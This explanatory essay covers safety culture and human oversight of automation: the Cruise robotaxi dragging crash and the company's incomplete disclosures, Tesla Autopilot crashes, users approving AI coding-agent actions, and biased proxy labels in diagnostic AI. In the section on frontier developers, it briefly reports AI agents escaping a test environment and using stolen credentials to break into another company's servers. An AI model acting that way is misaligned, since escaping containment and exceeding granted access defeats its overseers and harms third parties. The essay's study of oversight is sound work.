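On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to explain what the car did and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what the company told the authorities. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two accounts into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the source of most of the details below.

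A robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first, which took her 2.6 seconds. As she did so, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of its path by the time it arrived. California's rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

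Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, and its driver fled.

About two seconds later she entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet in front of it. The robotaxi was doing 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 5.2 m/s², roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, and a modern car on a dry road can brake much harder. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided the collision, even allowing for the brakes' response time. Instead, the software took about half a second to send the braking command, and the car was doing 18.6 mph when it hit her.

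A human driver could not have reacted fast enough to avoid this collision, but Exponent's analysis shows that the Cruise vehicle could have. Cruise's public summary of the findings, *Cruise Releases Third-Party Findings Regarding October 2*, calls the collision unavoidable, which is fair only by the standard of a human driver.

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of the way of traffic instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it would have after a frontal impact. It was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to, but an error in its map compounded the mistake. The car dragged the woman 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

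The car stopped only because one of its wheels was spinning against her body, which the software mistook for a mechanical problem. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

Contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. One of them later said, "You could see and hear the bumps." If the car had waited for them, they could have told it to stay where it was. Koopman repeats this point in a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), and also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car until the technology was more mature.

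Koopman conjectures that the car did not wait because Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly after a collision. In the summer of 2023, they had repeatedly stalled in traffic and blocked streets, and the city and the press had criticised the company severely. If he is right, Cruise responded sensibly to one problem but in doing so removed a protection against another. He also thinks that Cruise took the human drivers out too early, for business and publicity reasons. State regulators had permitted this, however, so the misjudgement was not Cruise's alone.

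### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Information about the crash spread slowly inside Cruise. At 9:49 p.m., 20 minutes after the crash, the company's incident team in San Francisco labelled it a minor collision, although emergency crews were already at the scene. By 10:17, contractors had arrived and seen blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after hitting her. Cruise upgraded the crash to a major one at 11:31. But the crisis team received no clear message that the car had driven on with her beneath it until an engineer sent one at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the Arizona staff had watched it happen.

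Cruise staff had dropped the response plan because it was "too manually intensive." The crisis team focused mostly on the press. Managers were determined to correct early reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, which the Nissan had caused. A bystander called the emergency services, and nobody at Cruise appears to have done so.

According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning, including some who were about to brief officials. The company planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself."

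| Date (2023) | Audience | What Cruise provided | Dragging discussed or described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Journalists | A video that ended at about the moment the robotaxi reached her | No |
| 3 October | Federal road-safety regulator | The full video, over a faulty connection, then the file within hours | No |
| 3 October | California Department of Motor Vehicles | A video, over a faulty connection | No |
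| 3 October | City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without faults | Yes |
| 3 October | Federal road-safety regulator | A written one-day report | No |
| 11 October | Federal road-safety regulator | A written ten-day report | No |
| 2 November | Federal road-safety regulator | A written 30-day report and a recall of 950 vehicles | Yes |

The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Nine people left the company in December over its response, and the chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications also left. Cruise then cut 24 per cent of its workforce. GM stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

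Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. It also criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

That verdict may be too mild. The lawyers did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. They represented GM as well as Cruise, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that their report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The lawyers attributed the omission in the one-day report to a paralegal with little oversight, but Koopman found in their report that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications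 director had both approved a draft account that left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

All these omissions came after the woman was injured, but they could have affected the next person a car hit. The chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet on the road. The cars drove in California for three more weeks, and the recall came only in November. If a regulator had known on 3 October that the cars might drive off with someone underneath, it could have acted then.

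The case also supports the view that safety culture involves more than honesty. Cruise chose to have its car move again after hitting something it could not identify, and that choice was easy to question. Its engineers may still have been right when they told each other at the time that nobody could reasonably have expected a pedestrian to land in front of the car from the next lane.

### Frontier AI developers in 2026

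The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models now face commercial pressure at least as strong as Boeing's. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms of drift operate in these companies at once. The companies compete to release first, and they treat good scores on standard tests and earlier releases without catastrophe as evidence that the next model is safe. Safety researchers' findings may never reach the people who decide whether to release a model. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft.

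The argument is strongest on oversight, because anyone can read those policies and see who enforces them. It is weaker on what happens inside the companies, because the public evidence comes largely from researchers who resigned and explained why, and people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Its evidence fits both drift and organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and AI developers are far more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing were.

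Two events from the autumn of 2026 bear on the question, and they point in different directions.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The dispute followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

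OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

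Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them. But the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and that could be true even if every dismissal was justified. Staff who are unsure what the rules allow will also avoid things that are permitted. OpenAI could reduce the damage by explaining what kinds of contact with an outside evaluator are allowed.

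Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave some evidence of restraint. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the next generation would require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than the company had at the time. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay, which Anthropic would extend if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14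 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

This is the kind of choice the nuclear definition covers, because Anthropic gave up time in a race before anything had gone wrong. It also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, as NASA once had. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial".

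In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

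Both men may be right, because a delay can be expensive for a company and still make little difference to the world. The expense is the stronger evidence about culture. But it is the chief executive's own account, and it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for care was valuable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is open about using such rewards. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices. A decision from the top is also weak evidence of whether a junior engineer at Anthropic could stop a training run, which is closer to what the OpenAI dispute is about.

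### Measuring culture before an accident

Researchers usually measure safety culture with anonymous questionnaires that ask staff, for example, whether their manager would stop work over a hazard, or whether reporting a mistake would get them into trouble. In ordinary workplaces, better scores are modestly correlated with fewer injuries. This is partly because injuries lower the scores, as people who have just seen a colleague get hurt give their managers lower marks.

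This would be hard to repeat for AI. Falls and cuts are common enough to count, whereas the AI accidents that matter most are rare and the companies are few. Even a very good questionnaire would need many years of data before anyone could show that it predicted these accidents. Kroll and colleagues note that no study of risk reduction can treat the absence of accidents as proof that a system was safe.

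Hendrycks and Mazeika, drawing on earlier work on system safety, claim that nothing matters more for avoiding accidents than repairing a poor safety culture. This goes well beyond what safety culture scores have shown. Most of the support for it comes from investigations of disasters, which are seriously weak as evidence because investigators look for bad culture where something has already gone wrong.

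Barkett and colleagues concede that their three historical cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. They cite as support a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. But if drift is present nearly everywhere, finding it in a company is weak evidence that the company is about to have an accident. Suppose nine in ten organisations that suffered a disaster had earlier overruled a warning, and so had eight in ten of those that never had a disaster. Learning that a company overruled a warning should then raise our estimate of its odds of disaster by only an eighth.

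Kroll and colleagues list the loss of the submarine USS Scorpion in 1968 as an example of a rush culture, because the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from her overhaul to get her back into service sooner. However, the Navy's inquiry never established why she sank. The shortened overhaul is a plausible cause, but it attracts attention mainly in hindsight, because the submarine was lost.

Some people judged safety culture to be weak before they knew the outcome, so the judgement is not always a label applied with hindsight. An Uber manager complained about weak discipline and solo operators five days before the Tempe crash. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to scale back its operations, about six weeks before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. These are only two cases, and nobody keeps a list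 of the warnings that turned out to be wrong, but they show that outsiders and junior managers can sometimes see trouble in advance.

They observed conduct, which is easier to check than attitudes. An auditor could run a drill and time how long bad news takes to get from a contractor to the person who can ground the fleet. At Cruise, such a drill would have exposed a delay of hours. An auditor could also ask for a list of the safeguards removed in the past year, with the name of whoever approved their combined removal, or count how many safety objections had changed a decision. No one has yet shown that these measures predict accidents either, but a company can fail them without an accident having happened.

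Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test, from published documents, whether an AI developer is learning or drifting. Companies often revise their safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, the revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive. A researcher could classify years of revisions without needing anyone's permission. However, a rival's new model is often both a competitive threat and new evidence of what such models can do, so timing alone may not distinguish learning from drift.

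### Why a company cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn AI companies against treating a better safety culture as something they can acquire ready-made. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers tend to think of culture as an operating system that will do its job once installed. In their view, culture only determines which actions people regard as possible and legitimate. It can make a junior pilot feel entitled to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on who has the authority and whether the organisation has already decided to accept the short-term loss.

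They apply the warning to measures they otherwise favour. For example, a company can appoint an official critic to look for ways a product could fail, but in experiments on teams, a devil's advocate has had little effect when the others knew that the dissent was only a role. They also find little research on whether documentation makes anything safer, despite several competing standards for describing datasets and models. A large amount of irrelevant paperwork can hide a danger better than having no paperwork at all.

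Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, in 2023, rates had risen, and losses on the bank's bonds set off the run that destroyed it.

They recommend settling the argument in advance instead. Their best example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. These engineers agree with management on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service may be unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes a month. Once outages have used up the budget, the team holds back new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review afterwards. An engineer who wants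 to delay a launch can therefore point to an existing agreement rather than argue afresh against a deadline.

The method only partly transfers to AI safety. Downtime is easy to measure, and a company can plan for some of it, but nobody would accept a permitted number of injured pedestrians each month. A developer could instead set the threshold on hazards. For instance, a robotaxi company might agree to take its fleet off the road after a certain number of illegal passes of school buses.

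Critics inside the company need similar backing. Kroll and colleagues want them to have independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They suggest holding a premortem before a launch. The team imagines that the project has already failed and each member explains why, so that people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Kroll and colleagues also want records that let an investigator trace a system's behaviour back to the decision that produced it.

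Such commitments are easiest to keep when they also serve the business, as they do for a website that loses customers whenever it goes down. Kroll and colleagues expect voluntary measures to fail when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, and they look to regulation and legal protection for people who report hazards.

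## Why operators and users stop checking

Companies that deploy imperfect AI usually count on a person to catch its mistakes. Uber counted on the operator in the driver's seat, and companies that make AI coding tools often count on a programmer to approve each command. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

Psychologists distinguish two versions of the problem, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is poor monitoring by a person who is watching a machine do a job, and it contributed to the Tempe crash. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, and it arises when the machine advises a person who makes the decision.

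They also sort the resulting mistakes by what the person did. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. In an error of commission, someone does the wrong thing because the system recommended it. Suppose an AI program is tidying a developer's files. If it silently deletes the wrong folder and she doesn't notice, she has made an error of omission. If it tells her the folder is unused and she approves the deletion, although a glance inside would have shown her a colleague's work, she has made an error of commission. Better alarms can prevent errors of omission, but they won't help when the system makes a wrong recommendation with high confidence.

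Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Novices and experts alike were susceptible to them. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

### The laboratory evidence

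*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple PC flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

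The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than the others were.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving the rest for the participant. After the fourth block, people whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of its failures, while detection stayed low among those whose routine was constant. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last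 20 minutes. The constant-routine group then improved but never caught up with the others.

To explain this, the researchers draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that similar encounters reinforce that view. If a routine's reliability keeps changing, people never form a fixed view of it.

Some of this neglect seems reasonable, because the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, and some participants had a routine that caught 14 of 16 problems. But participants whose routine missed seven of 16 had more reason to watch it, and they did not monitor it significantly better. They still overlooked most of the problems it missed.

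The machine's consistency affected how closely people watched it, while its level of reliability had no detectable effect, though the groups were small. That also complicates the usual lesson of the experiment, that people watch a machine less the more reliable it is. Extending the finding to a machine that fails once in a thousand hours is an inference, but a plausible one, because a person who never sees a failure has even less reason to look for one.

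The 1993 participants caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having something else to do. But removing every other task does not fully prevent lapses in monitoring. In a driving simulator, people whose job was to watch for hazards in a partially automated car got worse at it over a 40-minute drive and found the work stressful.

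### When a more reliable system does more harm

Complacency cancels out the benefit of a better system if at least as many failures go uncaught as before. If people use a system n times, it fails in a fraction f of those uses, and the person watching catches a fraction d of the failures, then n × f × (1 − d) failures go uncaught. An improvement lowers f, but it may also lower d. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 trips.

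| System | Failures | Share the person catches | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Five times as reliable, person slightly less attentive | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Five times as reliable, person much less attentive | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Five times as reliable, person not watching | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Twenty times as reliable, person not watching | 5 | 0% | 5 |

With a fivefold improvement, total harm falls if the driver still catches 70 per cent of failures and rises if she catches only 30 per cent. The break-even point is 50 per cent. In general, harm falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than the share of missed failures grows.

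The damage complacency can do is limited. A person who catches 90 per cent of failures misses one in ten, so if she stops watching completely, ten times as many get through. If an improved system fails less than a tenth as often as before, it therefore causes less harm even if nobody watches it. The dangerous case is a moderate improvement to a system that people had been monitoring well, because the failures they stop catching can outnumber the ones the improvement prevents.

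People may also use a better system more often or in harder conditions, which increases n and can raise the total. The total can also rise over time because attention may take months to fade, so a new version can look safer in its first weeks, while its users are still wary, than it will a year later.

### Drivers

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla driver-assistance software that steered and controlled speed but left the driver responsible for watching the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that neither Brown nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck.

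According to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Autopilot Alerted Driver to Retake Wheel Seven Times* (2017), the car was travelling at about 74 mph. In the 37 minutes before the crash, it detected hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds and warned Brown seven times to hold it.

The car inferred attention from the driver's hands, but a driver can satisfy such a system by briefly touching the wheel without looking up. Raji and Dobbe quote the NTSB's judgement that this "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". The agency also found that Brown had relied too much on the software and had not understood its limits.

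Brown's long drive fits the laboratory results in which attention fades over half an hour, but a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 does not. Truckinginfo reported that a Tesla hit a crossing trailer at about 68 mph, roughly ten seconds after its driver had switched Autopilot on. The car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time. Ten seconds is too short for vigilance to wear down, so the driver probably already trusted Autopilot from earlier trips. A warning triggered only after a long spell of inattention would have come too late.

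In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. No one was injured. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and to Autopilot's design, which allowed him to stop paying attention.

The federal road-safety regulator took much longer to reach a similar view. In January 2017 it reported finding no safety defect in the Autopilot software of Brown's car. In December 2023, after the regulator had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

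A jury has also held a manufacturer partly responsible for a driver's poor monitoring. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo that killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million in damages. The jury assigned the other two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone.

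### Approving the actions of AI agents

Far more people now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents stop and ask for permission before a risky step, but this safeguard works only if the person reads the request.

The best measurement comes from a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which is about the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

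The true rate for working programmers may be higher, because the testers were using an artificial environment and had none of their own work to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low number. Some of the decline within sessions may arise because people who click without reading complete more requests and are therefore overrepresented by the fiftieth. Even if the true rate were three times as high, users would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

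Approval rates from real use are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but most requests are harmless and should be approved. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether, which is stronger evidence than the approval rate.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

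Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent actions, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with actions. This gap is serious because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

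Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey can't show what causes the difference.

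Changes in reviewers' behaviour over time are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second half. They also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. They did not become more lenient towards code written by humans in the same projects.

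The researchers lean towards habituation as the explanation. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. But better code also attracts fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. The companies behind the agents updated them during the period, so a good part of the change may have been justified.

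Poor checking leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval lacked the information the user needed to judge it. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

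Users can still oversee an agent when they approve actions without reading them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for surprises. That is a reasonable way to supervise slow or reversible work, but it doesn't protect against a single command that erases a database.

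If people catch only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, they already miss 86.4 per cent. If they stopped checking entirely, the number getting through would rise by only 16 per cent, and an agent that made a seventh fewer dangerous mistakes would make up for that. When the check is this weak, improving the agent matters much more than keeping the user attentive.

### Safety culture among users

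Most of the conditions that make people stop checking are under an organisation's control. Workload seems to be the most important, because people in the laboratory studies became complacent only when they had other tasks. A manager who gives a second job to the person watching a machine therefore weakens the safeguard, as Uber did when it cut its test crews to one person.

Time pressure also leads people to check less. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues named it as one of the things that determined how closely they supervised an agent. If an employer buys agents to double its programmers' output and then asks the programmers to read every request, the two instructions conflict, and the programmers will probably follow the one their manager measures.

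Higher stakes don't necessarily lead to more careful checking. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unreviewed approval than the other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Only a fifth of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, and an employer without such records can't tell whether anyone is checking.

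Training is useful because people learn what a system can't do, which Brown apparently did not know. But it does little to prevent complacency, given the 2010 review's findings on practice and instructions.

Freedom to report errors also matters because one person sees too few failures to judge how reliable a system is. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses and an employee uses it 20 times a day. She will see about one failure every two years, so her own experience will give her little reason to be careful. An organisation with 1,000 such employees will see about two failures every working day. If they report these failures, including the ones they nearly missed, everyone can learn how reliable the system is. If people are punished for reporting that they missed a check, each will go on trusting the system because they have rarely or never seen it fail.

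In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They also warn that human review is only nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, all of which the organisation controls.

### Which countermeasures work

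A camera that follows the driver's eyes is better than a sensor in the steering wheel because it measures attention more closely. The system still has to prompt a response in time. Before the Tempe crash, Uber relied on recordings, which could not do that, and afterward it added a chime that could. A driver can also look at the road without taking anything in. Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, yet the NTSB found overreliance in both fatal BlueCruise crashes it investigated.

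Adding a second operator helps less than it would if the two people missed failures independently, because the same long run of good behaviour reassures both of them. If each independently missed 30 per cent of failures, together they would miss only 9 per cent. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second person probably does more to prevent gross neglect, such as watching television at the wheel.

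Shorter shifts are a sensible protection against fatigue, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent complacency. In the laboratory, the effect appeared after about 20 minutes, well within Uber's new four-hour limit. In the 1992 experiment, the gap between the two groups kept growing across four separate sessions, so starting a new session did not restore people's attention. At Delray Beach, no time limit would have made a difference.

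If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, asking less often should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this idea on 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve every action let 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones through.

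Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were shown. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already made the risky decisions. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this happened, but it does show that fewer interruptions don't automatically make people more careful.

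People may check requests more carefully when the requests are more informative. Wu and colleagues report that developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, though this may only be because careful people do both. Claude Code users also reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns.

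Kasneci and Kasneci recommend making people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. This would slow people down, but the article is a perspective piece, and they don't test whether writing justifications improves the decisions. People who must write 50 justifications a day may well start pasting in the same one.

Another approach is to have people do the task themselves from time to time. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, participants alternated every ten minutes between doing a task manually and letting the computer do it. Returning to manual control caused no lasting loss of performance, which suggests that the practice is at least practical. The study did not measure whether alternating made people better at catching failures.

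The best-supported idea is to let people see the machine fail. In the laboratory, people detected more than 80 per cent of failures when the machine's reliability varied unpredictably, a far larger effect than anyone has shown for the other measures. Making a safety-critical system less reliable would be dangerous, but an organisation can plant harmless failures, as the vendor did with its dangerous-looking commands. Nobody knows whether this would keep people alert for months, but it would at least let the organisation measure what share of failures its staff catch, before a real one gets through.

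## How diagnostic AI arrives at a wrong answer

Anyone who checks a diagnostic system's advice needs some idea of how the system goes wrong. The fault may lie in its training, in the hospital that uses it, or in the data someone entered. Several of these faults don't show up in a model's test scores.

### Labels that stand in for illness

Developers train a diagnostic model on the records of past patients, each with a label meant to show whether the patient was ill. Illness is hard to record, so developers often base the label on something easier to count. The model learns to predict this substitute, and it can do so very accurately while being wrong about who is ill.

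The best-documented case is an American model that predicted health costs and underestimated Black patients' needs. It did not diagnose disease, but it was supposed to select patients for extra care according to how ill they were. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the model's inputs and scores from a large academic hospital, along with the later records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

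The developer had trained the model to predict what each patient would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Closing that gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The bias arose even though the developer had left race out of the inputs.

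To measure how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data, changing only what they predicted. Among the patients each model ranked in its top 3 per cent, 14.1 per cent were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was modestly worse at finding expensive patients, with its top group accounting for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model. Much of the bias therefore came from the choice of what to predict, and a developer who tested only how well the model predicted costs would have missed it.

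A medically correct label can also be the wrong thing to train a model to predict. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) reviews models that assess lumps in the thyroid gland. Most of these models learn to predict whether a pathologist would find cancer, but some thyroid cancers would never have harmed the patient. A model that finds more of these harmless cancers scores better and may lead to more needless surgery. Surgeons also remove only the nodules that worry them, so a model trained on surgical results has learned from an unusual minority of nodules.

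### How often an alarm is right

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Three measures describe how well such an alarm works:

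- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

A doctor who has just received an alert needs the third measure, which depends heavily on how common the condition is.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Its published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

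| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

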